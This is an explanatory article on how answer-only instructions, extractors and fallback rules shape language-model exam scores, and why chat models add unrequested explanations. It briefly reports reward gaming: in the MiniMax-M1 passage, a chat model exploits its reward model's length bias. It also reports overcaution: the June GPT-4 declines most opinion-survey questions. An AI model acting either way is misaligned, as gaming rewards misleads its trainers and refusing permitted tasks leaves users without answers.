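# Answer-only instructions in chat models and their effect on exam scores

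## How a chat model's reply becomes an exam score

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to written messages. Researchers often measure what such a model knows by giving it an exam, which is a fixed set of questions, usually multiple-choice, with an answer key. They report the percentage of right answers, which readers use to compare models. An exam can have thousands of questions, so a program marks the replies. To make marking easier, researchers often add an answer-only instruction, which is a request that the model reply with only the answer, for example one option letter (A, B, C or D).

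Models do not always follow the instruction. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked 26 small open-source models for one letter and added "do not respond with any other text at all". Some replies contained a letter, some a letter and the option's text, and some an explanation with the answer at the end. Others repeated the list of choices without picking one. Those models date from 2023, but Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) warn in *MHGraphBench*, a mental-health exam with a letter-only instruction, that replies from commercial models may still contain explanations or several letters, and that this affects the scores.

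### One question, five replies

In an invented example, a chat model has to pick the planet with the shortest year from A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars and D. Earth. The right answer is B. The prompt ends with "Write the answer only: A, B, C or D."

To mark the reply, a program needs a single answer to compare with the key. Getting that answer from the reply is called answer extraction, and the program or model that does it is the extractor. Suppose a very simple extractor returns the first capital letter from A to D that stands by itself. The table shows what it does with five possible replies. The stated answer is the one a careful human reader would take from the reply.

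| Reply | Stated answer | Extractor returns |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | B |
| B. Mercury is closest to the Sun and needs only 88 days. | B | B |
| Mercury | B | nothing |
| A looks plausible, but the answer is B. | B | A |
| Years get longer with distance from the Sun. Venus needs 225 days, Earth 365 and | none | nothing |

A reply complies if it has the requested form, whether or not its answer is right. Only the bare "B" complies here, though a bare "C" would too. The reply that adds a sentence about Mercury does not comply, but the extractor can still read its answer.

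The extractor returns no answer for "Mercury" or the unfinished sentence, so both are unparsed replies. "A looks plausible, but the answer is B" is a misread reply because the extractor returns an answer other than the stated one.

The score for the five replies depends on the scorer. Strict scoring credits only right answers in the requested form, here one reply out of five, or 20%. Lenient scoring credits any right stated answer that the scorer can recover from the reply, here four out of five, or 80%. The simple extractor gives 40% if the scorer marks unparsed replies wrong.

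In *Make a Choice! Knowledge Base Question Answering with In-Context Learning* (2023), a model reasoned in writing and then chose an option. An extractor found a valid letter in 93.5% of the replies. About one in six of the failures gave more than one letter, and about one in six gave the option's content instead of its letter.

Benchmarks (published exams for models) also differ in how they score a reply that contains two option letters. *EffGen* (2026) takes the first letter, which would make the planet reply wrong. *ABCD* (2026) keeps the last match of each pattern it searches for, which would make the same reply right. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) gives credit only when the extracted text contains exactly one option letter.

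### From prompt to average

Scoring follows much the same order everywhere. *Concepts & Architecture* describes how lm-evaluation-harness, a program many researchers use to run exams, builds the prompt, collects the reply, filters it, compares the result with the answer key, and averages over the questions. Filtering includes steps such as answer extraction.

The prompt starts as a row in a table. *Solvers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, shows two rows from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. One asks for the degree of a field extension in algebra, lists the options 0, 4, 2 and 6, and gives B as the correct answer. Inspect puts a letter in front of each option, adds the instruction and sends the text to the model.

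The model then writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Researchers cap the number of tokens, and the model stops at the cap even if it is still reasoning, as in the unfinished reply about Venus and Earth. Khatun and Brown allowed 1,000 tokens, and Liu and colleagues allowed 120. Hasan and Lwowski (2026) allowed 16 wherever the expected answer was a letter. Their paper, *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, is an audit of the marking programs of eight benchmarks for models that read both images and text.

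Hasan and Lwowski tested whether a 16-token cap, which leaves little room for an explanation, was causing unparsed replies. On MMAD, a set of questions about defects in industrial parts, raising the cap to 64 tokens lowered the unparsed share only from 29% to 27% for Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.2-11B. These models were still describing the picture or answering in words.

The next step is extraction, which most extractors do with regular expressions. These are text patterns that a program searches for, such as "answer is" followed by a letter. The simple extractor for the planet question could use `\b[A-D]\b`, where `[A-D]` matches any one capital letter from A to D and `\b` marks the edge of a word. Inspect's *Standard Scorers* gives a simpler example, in which the pattern `\d+` (one or more digits) extracts 42 from "The answer is 42".

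Researchers search the reply for several patterns in order. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor to MMLU, searches first for "answer is" and a letter, the form specified in its prompt, and if that fails, for "Answer:" and a letter. Liu and colleagues look first for an explicit "Answer:", then for a letter at the start of the reply, and then for a letter anywhere in it.

Each answer gets 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise, and the exam score is the average. Researchers can score the same replies twice, as in an example in lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics* that uses one scorer named "strict-match" and another named "flexible-match".

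In *INCLUDE-2.0*, an exam in 91 languages, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) similarly let the models reason first but required the final letter inside a pair of answer tags. Their strict scorer gives zero to any reply without a well-formed tag. After looking at the replies, they added a softer scorer that also accepts a letter with other text inside the tag, a bare letter, a leading letter followed by text, and the phrase "answer is" with a letter. They acknowledge that scoring generated answers in a set format may mix knowledge of the subject with skill at following instructions. People disagree about whether a score should include that skill, but the arithmetic below holds either way.

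### The score as a formula

Let c be the share of replies that the extractor parses, a the accuracy among those parsed replies, and g the average credit that the scorer gives to an unparsed reply. The score S is then

S = c × a + (1 − c) × g

For the five planet replies, c is 3/5, because the extractor returned a letter three times. Two of those three letters were right, so a is 2/3. With g = 0, the score is 3/5 × 2/3, or 40%, as before.

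The value of c can be close to 1 or far below it. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), regular expressions failed to parse 0.1% of Gemma-3 27B's replies on MMLU and 21.8% of Llama-3 3B's. On MMLU-Pro, the failure rate for the same Llama model reached 47.4%. Small models tend to do worse, but there are exceptions. On GPQA, a hard science exam, 21.2% of replies from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model were unparsed, against 4.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The wording of the pattern also matters. In *ABCD*, the phrase the prompt requested appeared in over 95% of replies from most models, but in only about 70 to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models.

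The value of g depends on the fallback rule, which is how the scorer handles an unparsed reply. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* treats a reply without the required pattern as incorrect and keeps it in the average, so g is 0. *MMLU-Pro* picks an option at random. A random pick gives an average g of 0.25 with four options and 0.1 with ten, the most that *MMLU-Pro* offers.

Other rules affect c by reducing the number of unparsed replies. A scorer can try a looser second pattern or send the prompt again. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, resent the prompt to three models that had a noticeable number of unparsed replies. Seventeen of its 21 models had no unparsed replies after processing.

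*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unparsed replies from the calculation. The score is then a, which amounts to setting g equal to a and assuming that the model would have done just as well on the unparsed replies. The paper defends this on the grounds that the models caused the failures themselves, through contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition. That seems a better reason for marking the replies wrong. Inspect's built-in scorers exclude a reply only when a second model does the grading and its verdict is unreadable, which is not the fault of the model under test.

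Some fallback rules are stranger and can make g very large. When MMAD's own marking program can't parse a reply, it picks the option whose text most resembles the reply, however faint the resemblance. In an example from Hasan and Lwowski, a model is asked whether a part is defective, yes or no, and replies "The object is a nail." The program converts this to "Yes", which happens to be correct.

In their figures for Pixtral, 489 of 1,670 replies contained no letter, even though the prompt asked for the option's letter "directly", so c is about 0.71. Pixtral scores 44.4% when unparsed replies are marked wrong, which puts a at about 63%, and 65.6% under MMAD's rule. The extra 21.2 points all come from the unparsed 29%, so g must be about 0.72, well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Human readers looked at 110 such replies from Pixtral and Llama and found that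 the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, so most of the extra credit went to replies that gave no answer. The choice of rule made no difference for the three models in the audit that reliably wrote a letter on MMAD.

The formula has no separate term for misread replies. They count as parsed because the extractor returned an answer, so their effect is included in *a*. A misreading usually takes away a point the model had earned, though it can also give credit for a wrong answer by luck.

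The only way to tell how common misreadings are is to check the replies themselves. Khatun and Brown checked 1,809 by hand. Their script had extracted a letter from 1,081 of them and got 86 wrong, or 8%. It had declared the other 728 unreadable, and only 7 of those were errors. Nearly all the script's mistakes were therefore in replies it seemed to have read successfully. The sample included some very weak models and, where possible, equal numbers of replies from each model, so the 8% is not a guide to the error rate for a good model today.

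Misreadings still occur with recent models, though they can be rare. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models for numerical ratings and took the last number in each reply. The model grok-4.3 sometimes gave its rating before explaining it, so the extractor recorded a later number in 25 of 2,400 trials. In 14 of those, the wrong number was within the permitted range, so a range check could not have caught it.

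The error can still be large when c is perfect. Hasan and Lwowski ran MMAD on a reasoning model, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. Every reply was parsable, but the model restated the options while reasoning, so its score was 78.4% if the extractor kept the last matching letter and 68.9% if it kept the first.

### How the ranking of two models can reverse

In an invented example, Model X states the right answer on 80% of the items, and the extractor parses 98% of its replies. Model Y states the right answer on 85% of the items, and the extractor parses 85% of its replies. If the extractor misreads no replies, and an unparsed reply is as likely as any other to contain the right answer, then a is 80% for X and 85% for Y.

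If replies whose answers the scorer can't recover earn no credit (g = 0), X scores 0.98 × 80 = 78.4 and Y scores 0.85 × 85 = 72.3. Replacing those answers with random guesses among four options adds 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 points for X and 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 for Y. If the scorer could recover every stated answer, X would score 80 and Y would score 85.

| Treatment of unparsed replies | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
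|---|---|---|---|
| Mark wrong (g = 0) | 78.4 | 72.3 | X |
| Guess among four options (g = 0.25) | 78.9 | 76.0 | X |
| Recover every stated answer | 80 | 85 | Y |

Y's answers are more accurate, but it ranks second under two of the three treatments. Scoring unparsed replies as random guesses halves X's lead, but X still ranks first. If unparsed replies are marked wrong, the extractor would have to parse about 92% of Y's replies for Y to match X, since 0.92 × 85 is roughly 78.4. With random guessing, the figure is about 90%.

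Y's score depends heavily on the independence assumption. If Y's unparsed replies were exactly the 15% with wrong answers, marking them wrong would not lower its score, which would be 85. If they all contained right answers, it would score 70. With 85% of its answers right and 85% of its replies parsed, Y could therefore score anywhere from 70 to 85.

The independence assumption fails badly on MMAD. Of the 110 unparsed replies that people read, 17% stated the right answer in words. Among parsed replies, accuracy was about 63% for Pixtral and 83% for Llama, based on the published scores. If the assumption held, reading every reply would add about 18 points to Pixtral's 44.4%. At a rate of 17%, it would add about 5. A low parse rate can therefore hide a lot of knowledge, as it does for model Y, or fairly little, and c alone does not show which.

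Hasan and Lwowski found no robust change in the ranking of their five models when they altered only the fallback rule. Changing the extractor had a larger effect. The marking program of ScienceQA, a school science exam, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." When they changed its extractor to accept both, Llama's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3%, moving the model from last place to fourth.

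## Why chat models explain when told not to

Pixtral and Llama still described industrial parts when Hasan and Lwowski asked them for one letter. Such replies have five plausible causes. Training may reward long replies or teach models to write out steps before answering. Chat products encourage courtesies and formatting. The instruction may be unclear, or the model may have low confidence in its answer. Several of these causes can apply at once, but they predict different patterns. A model that training has made wordy should be wordy on every task, while one that writes more when its confidence is low should mostly add explanations to questions that are hard for it.

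### Preference training and length

Developers train chat models partly on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. The developers then train the chat model to write replies that score well. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two replies, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers the first is

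P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to give longer replies higher scores regardless of quality. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) represents it by splitting the score into quality and length parts, so that r = quality + ρ × number of tokens.

Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.01 and a chat model can answer the planet question with "B" (one token) or with "B" and a 60-token explanation. The explanation adds 0.6 to the score. If the two replies are equally good, the formula gives a 65% chance that a rater prefers the longer one. The bare letter scores higher only if its quality is more than 0.6 higher, for example because it obeys the instruction. Over many training examples, the model would learn to explain.

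Reward models do seem to favor longer replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward, including for models whose training was meant to remove length bias. A correction made no significant difference in two cases and raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 in another. Some longer replies are better, so the correlation alone probably overstates the bias.

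*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, has more direct evidence. Its developers found that their reward models scored longer outputs above potentially better shorter ones. Fixes made before training often failed, so they monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model when the chat model began to exploit its length bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the more common corrections, which are to divide the reward by the reply's length, train the reward model to ignore length, or use regression to remove the effect of length afterwards.

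*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the bias makes chat models wordier. It trained the small open model Qwen3-8B in two ways. A standard method increased the model's average reply to a set of open-ended requests from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the reward to counter length increased the average to only 1,178 tokens, while still raising the model's score on those requests from 77.2 to 92.8.

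But none of these experiments tested whether length bias makes a model add an explanation when told to give only the answer. Raters who see an answer-only instruction may well prefer the reply that obeys it, and a reward model can learn that preference too. So length bias is only a plausible reason for disobeying an answer-only instruction, although it is a well-supported reason for long replies in general.

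### Training to reason first

Models often answer hard questions better when they write out the steps, so developers train them to do this. A model with no separate place for its reasoning must put the steps in its reply or skip them. To follow an answer-only instruction, it has to skip them, which goes against much of its training.

OpenAI addresses this trade-off in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, it ranks a good answer, with or without an explanation after it, above reasoning followed by a good answer, and ranks both far above a poor answer (OpenAI, 2025). On hard problems, OpenAI therefore wants a model that cannot reason out of the user's sight to put avoiding errors ahead of answering directly, even if its reply looks like "an inner monologue".

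In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The best reply gives an estimate of about 100, then the assumptions behind it. Giving the reasoning first is a minor fault, and giving only the estimate is a violation because it leaves out the explanation. The user did not ask for only the answer, so the example does not justify ignoring such a request. But a model trained on many examples like this would get a lot of practice at explaining.

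If this account is right, reasoning models should obey the instruction more often, because they can work through the problem before the visible reply begins. The best test would be to give one model the same exam with hidden reasoning on and then off, and compare how often it explains its answers. Without that comparison, the evidence for this account is indirect.

### Chat defaults and hidden prompts

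Most people who write to a chat model want a conversation. The 2025 Spec tells models to assume this unless the request suggests that a program will read the output. In a conversation, the model should use Markdown (symbols that mark headings, bold text and lists) and may ask follow-up questions. For a program, it should produce exactly what the request specifies, with no surrounding text.

A few words can decide which of these applies. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer asks for an HTML form, "just the form", with no Markdown formatting. The model should return only the code, and starting with "Sure!" is a violation. If the developer leaves out the words about Markdown, OpenAI instead considers the reply with "Sure!" right and the bare code wrong. An exam prompt that ends with "Write the answer only" seems to call for output meant for a program, but a model could plausibly misjudge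 a less explicit prompt.

Even a direct answer can be longer than a scorer accepts. When the question is the capital of France, the Spec's example reply is "Paris is the capital of France." An extractor that compares the whole reply with "Paris" would find no match.

Chat products may also add a system prompt, which is text that the developer puts before the user's message and that the user usually doesn't see. Instructions in it to be friendly or give background conflict with the user's request for a bare answer. The evidence for this effect is weak. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *Getting ChatGPT to Provide answer with 0 commentary*, a user wanted the French for "blue" without an introductory sentence. Someone else got just "bleu" through the API, which programs use to send prompts to a model, but had also reworded the request, so the wording could explain the difference. Researchers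 usually run exams through an API, where a chat app's system prompt is normally absent but the model's habits from training remain.

OpenAI has since removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, and style should now depend more on what users prefer, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), which cites the changelog. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the new version on October 29, 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also updates its account of which instructions apply when they conflict.

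The revision probably changes little for someone who asks for a one-letter answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. Guidelines, the category that covered Markdown and length in 2025, are still weak defaults that a user can override, even implicitly. An explicit answer-only instruction should therefore take precedence under either version, and a model that adds an explanation anyway is not behaving as OpenAI intends. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the document.

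### Unclear and conflicting instructions

Some replies that look disobedient come from reasonable readings of the prompt. If a researcher writes only "Give the answer", a model could reply to the planet question with "B", "Mercury" or "B. Mercury". A model that replies "Mercury" has answered the question without adding anything.

The 2026 Spec may encourage the longest of the three answers, "B. Mercury". Mowshowitz notes that when a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can. This answer does so by giving both the letter and the name, but strict scoring would reject it if the researcher wanted only the letter.

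Parts of a prompt can also conflict, so that the model has to break one to obey another. A researcher might ask for step-by-step reasoning in the system prompt but end the question by asking for one letter, or ask for one letter but include worked examples that explain their answers. A request can also conflict with the developer's own rules. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user demands YES or NO to a question about a private person's phone number. Because either word would reveal something, the model should break the format and decline. If the only problem is that the best answer doesn't fit the requested format, the model should keep to the format and do its best.

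Unclear wording in the prompt is the easiest cause to test, since a researcher can reword the prompt and run the exam again. It clearly leads to some explanations, but it can't account for long ones after a prompt like Khatun and Brown's, which named the four letters and ruled out any other text.

### Writing more when unsure

People often hedge and ramble when they don't know something. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) looked for the same pattern in 14 models and called it verbosity compensation. They defined a verbose reply as one that could be shorter without losing meaning. To make verbose replies easy to count, they chose questions whose reference answers had at most three tokens and counted any longer reply as verbose. They told the models to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if they could.

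All 14 models gave verbose replies on all five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, 13.62%. The paper lists Mistral 7B's average as the highest, at 74.19%, but that model's rates on the five sets average only 53.6%. The abstract's figure of 50.40% for "GPT-4" is GPT-4o's rate on only one set, which asks about whole books and film scripts. GPT-4o's average was 29.39%.

Three tokens is a harsh limit. For example, "Pistacia has more species" counted as a verbose reply to a question about which of two genera has more species. The reply is wrong and repeats part of the question, but few readers would call it an explanation. Other verbose replies listed several possible answers, gave unrequested details, or were too vague to answer the question.

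Verbose replies were usually worse. Zhang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. Longer replies have more chances to include those words, but recall averaged 12 points lower for verbose replies across models and datasets. On questions adapted from MMLU, GPT-4o's recall was 81% for concise replies and 68% for verbose ones. There were exceptions, such as one set of questions about long documents on which Claude 3 Haiku scored 9 points higher when it was verbose.

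The researchers also estimated uncertainty for four models. For three open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens it writes. For the fourth, a closed model, they measured how much its replies varied when they repeated a question. Uncertainty rose with reply length in all four models, most sharply at around three tokens.

One proposed mechanism depends on the first token. When a model is confident, the token that starts the right answer has a much higher probability than the rest. When it is unsure, the probabilities are more even, and the most likely token may be a safe one that carries little information, such as "Average", the first word of a phrase from the question. A reply can't stop there, so the model has to keep writing. This explanation comes from inspecting examples. A stronger test would make a model more or less certain about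 the same question, perhaps by adding a hint to the source text, and check whether the length of the reply changed.

Hard questions might also need longer replies, in which case different models should be verbose on the same questions. The paper allows a rough check because the researchers also passed each verbose reply from one model to a stronger model for a second attempt. On the MMLU questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was verbose on about 21% of the questions where Gemma 2 9B had been verbose, and on about 6% of the others. A different pair showed the opposite pattern on questions about research papers, where GPT-4o was verbose on about 26% of the questions where Mistral 7B had been, and on 42% of the others. The question therefore matters in some cases, but it doesn't explain most of the variation between models.

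The main limitation for exams is that Zhang and colleagues removed ordinary multiple-choice questions. They used the MMLU options only as hints, and the models had to write the answer in words. A model choosing among four letters can be unsure and still write one token, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, it could help explain why unparsed replies on MMAD contained the right answer less often than parsed ones.

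All 14 models are now at least two years old. The study is still useful as an early attempt to measure the effect, but its percentages can't be used to predict how current models behave.

### Talkative models or difficult formats

A simpler explanation is that some models are verbose in general. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, June 2026) provides a test of this. The German-language benchmark, designed with the public sector in mind, has 39 models summarize documents, answer questions and extract topics. The topic extraction prompt is close to an answer-only instruction. Models had to return a short list of keywords separated by commas, with no additional text, and were given an approximate number of keywords.

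The researchers divided the length of each output by the expected length. On topic extraction, the best models had ratios near 1, and the worst wrote 20 to 60 times the expected length. Across the 39 models, the correlation between length ratio and score was −0.88. Much of that correlation comes from the scoring, which penalizes surplus topics and, in one of its two measures, also penalizes length directly. The correlation therefore does not show that wordy models were worse at finding the topics.

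The most informative case is Mistral Large 2.1, whose output was 21 times as long as the reference on topic extraction but 0.83 times as long on question answering. Dalerci and colleagues conclude that models are "not consistently verbose across tasks" and that the failures relate to the format of a particular task.

Part of the contrast is arithmetic, because a 100-word introduction makes a ten-word list 11 times as long but only doubles a 100-word answer. But this can't explain a ratio below 1, because a model that always added an introduction would not have written answers shorter than the references.

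This suggests that neither general talkativeness nor length bias fully explains the behavior, since a habit of writing more should show up in question answering too. A better guess is that preference training teaches a model what a good reply to each kind of request looks like, and that a bare list of keywords is an unusual reply. The same could be true of an exam answer that is only a letter.

Models still differ in how much they write. Google's Gemma models had an average length ratio of 1.26 on topic extraction, against 10.67 for the other models. SmolLM 1.7B wrote answers 52 times the reference length in the question-answering task, which did not restrict answers to keywords. So a model can have a general tendency to write too much or too little, which some tasks bring out more than others. A model's behaviour on another task is a poor guide to whether it will obey an answer-only instruction,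 so it has to be tested with that instruction.

DeepSeek R1 32B, a reasoning model, came ninth on the topic task, and it could hardly have done so if it had put a long explanation around its list. Training a model to reason evidently does not have to make it explain itself in the visible reply.

The benchmark provides less evidence about uncertainty. On question answering, wordier models scored lower, but Dalerci and colleagues caution that the wordiest were weak models that did badly on every measure. A weak model may write too much because it is unsure or because it follows instructions poorly. Separating these causes requires comparing one model's confident and unsure replies, as in the 2024 study, rather than comparing different models.

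### Checking the form of a reply by program

Some benchmarks directly measure whether models follow instructions. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues at Google published in 2023. Its prompts, about 500 in total, contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words, using no commas, or replying entirely in JSON (a structured data format).

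IFEval reports two results. For the strict result, the program checks the reply as the model wrote it. For the loose result, it also checks versions with Markdown asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, and the reply passes if any version does. Removing the first line gets rid of openings like "Sure, here it is:". A large gap between the two results would suggest that many of the failures come from courtesies and formatting, the third cause above.

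One of IFEval's 25 instruction types closely resembles an answer-only instruction. The model must reply with "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe." The program only checks that one of these sentences occurs somewhere in the reply, so a model that adds three paragraphs of reasons still passes, even under the strict check. A high IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer with only a letter when told to.

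Models can also overfit to the instructions used to test them. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that many had done so with a small set of checkable instructions like those in IFEval, and built a successor, IFBench, with 58 new ones. IFBench is a better test of whether a model can follow an unfamiliar instruction, but its overall score doesn't give the failure rate for any single instruction.

The German topic task is more informative about restrictions on extra text, and its results vary widely. Dalerci and colleagues suggest adding a separate measure for departures from the requested format, length or style, so that wordy replies and wrong answers no longer lower the same score. For an exam with one-letter answers, this is easy to do with the pattern `^[A-D]$`, which matches only if the whole reply is a single letter from A to D.

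## How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions differed in 2023

Two 2023 studies show how much the form of a reply can affect a comparison between models. Both tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. The first compared the March and June versions of each model. In the second, physicians gave both models Japan's medical licensing exam. The percentages they reported are now only of historical interest, but the scoring problems still arise.

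### Brackets and a capital letter

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June versions through OpenAI's API. They used the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to a low 0.1.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" includes a test with an instruction close to answer-only. The researchers gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 200 scientific papers and told it to answer yes or no, in square brackets, to whether each contained numbers. By their count, the March version followed the instruction on 99.5% of the abstracts and the June version on 0.5%.

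Capitalization probably explains most of this apparent collapse. Chen and colleagues report that the June version put its answer in brackets but consistently capitalized the first letter, which they counted as a failure. In the paper's example, the March version replied "[yes]" and the June version "[Yes]". The prompt showed the words in lower case but did not ask for lower case, and few readers would say the June version disobeyed it. An extractor that ignores case would probably have read nearly all the June replies, although the paper doesn't give that score.

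The study's prompt for a set of questions about prime numbers did ask for a capital letter, as "[Yes]" or "[No]", so a model that always capitalized the word would follow the instructions there but not on the abstracts.

The declines on some other instructions are harder to dismiss. When told to describe machine learning using only words that end in "n", the March version listed such words, while the June version wrote ordinary sentences. Compliance with requests like this fell from 55% to 10%, though on only 20 queries. On 100 sensitive questions, compliance with an instruction not to write "sorry" or "as an AI model" fell from 74% to 19%.

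GPT-4's compliance also fell by 24 points between versions when the researchers asked it to both remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word. It hardly changed when they asked for only one of these. GPT-4 therefore did get worse at following some instructions, but the 99-point drop on the bracketed answers is the weakest evidence for this.

### Correct programs with extra text

The researchers also gave the models 50 recent programming problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically. The prompt ended with "Generate the code only without any other text." They submitted each reply unchanged and called it directly executable if it was valid Python that passed LeetCode's tests.

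The share of directly executable replies fell sharply for both models. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put three backticks and the word "python" before its code and three backticks after it. These symbols mark a block of code in Markdown so that a chat app can display it neatly, but they cause an error when run as Python. Chen and colleagues then removed the text around the code and checked the programs again.

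| Version | Reply as written | Surrounding text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

From the March version to the June version, GPT-4's score fell by 42 points under strict scoring and rose by 18 under lenient scoring. The June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, but 30 of those programs failed as written because of the text around them. None of the March version's correct programs failed for this reason.

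Removing the extra text also reverses the trend in GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. The lead shrank from 30 points in March to 8 in June with the replies as written, but grew from 6 points to 22 with the extra text removed.

The evidence for a decline in compliance is stronger than the evidence for an improvement in programming. GPT-4's accepted replies fell from 26 to 5, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Its correct programs rose from 26 to 35, but if the two sets of results were independent samples, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. GPT-3.5 improved by a single problem. The conclusion that GPT-4's programming did not get much worse is safer than the conclusion that it got better.

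Unlike the capital letter, the backticks clearly broke the instruction. They matter to anyone whose software runs the reply directly, and Chen and colleagues call the change problematic even though more of the code was correct. The scores with the extra text removed are a better measure of how well the model can program.

The June version did not always add text. In a set of visual puzzles, the models had to complete a grid of numbers without generating any other text. GPT-4's average reply was 230 characters in March and 233 in June, and a three-character increase leaves little room for an explanation or even a pair of code markers.

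On one task, the June version of GPT-4 may have formatted its replies better than the March version. The models had to answer questions that drew on facts from several Wikipedia articles, using LangChain, a software framework that required replies in a set format. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while GPT-3.5's fell from 22.8% to 14.0%. In one example, the March GPT-4 correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but LangChain couldn't parse the reply. The paper offers such failures as one explanation for GPT-4's low March score but doesn't report how many occurred.

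Some replies also lacked a usable answer because the model refused to give one. When prompted to pick the single best option on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys, GPT-4 did so 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June. In one example, the June version replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. One of the options was "Refused", so the model could have declined within the requested format. A better extractor would not help with such a reply, because it contains no answer.

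### Prime numbers, behavior and capability

The study became famous for a different result from the first version of the paper, in which the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

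Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

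They argue more broadly that a model's capabilities are distinct from its behavior. A capability is something a model can do, and behavior is how it responds to a particular prompt, which may or may not show that capability. Models acquire capabilities in pretraining, a long and expensive stage of learning to predict text. Developers then shape behavior through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which they repeat regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability, so a new version may behave very differently while its capabilities stay about the same.

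Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the first paper checked only whether the code ran as written, so the newer model lost credit for adding text meant to be helpful. In response, the revised paper gives the scores with that text removed. Those scores support the objection, since GPT-4's behavior changed a lot but its programming ability apparently did not decline.

The revised paper tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites, which answers the criticism that every number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy still fell 33 points, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this test, so the March version of GPT-4 cannot have been doing only that. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, which still fits the critics' description.

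The revised test does not refute the claim that the models weren't really checking for divisors. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and it is easy to find a divisor for most of these. About two-thirds end in an even digit or a 5, and about 95% have a prime factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with prime factors below 30.

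By a rough calculation, the March version could have earned nearly all of its score by checking the last digit and otherwise answering "prime". The revised figures imply that the June version got 2.4% of the primes right, exactly as in the first test. If the March version also repeated its 97.6%, it needed to get only about 70% of the composites right to reach 84.0% overall, barely more than the two-thirds identifiable from the last digit.

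The published replies partly support both sides. In one, the March version listed the possible prime factors of 19,997 and said that none divided it, but showed no divisions. When the researchers asked again, it wrote out a quotient for each factor it tried. It also called 4,323 prime after writing that division by 3 left a remainder, although 4,323 is divisible by 3. The researchers checked eight of its replies by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.

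A second mathematical task in the revised paper gives better evidence that the written steps helped the models reach correct answers. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy was 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Always giving the most common count would score about 33%. The June version did little better than that, but the March version could not have scored so well by guessing.

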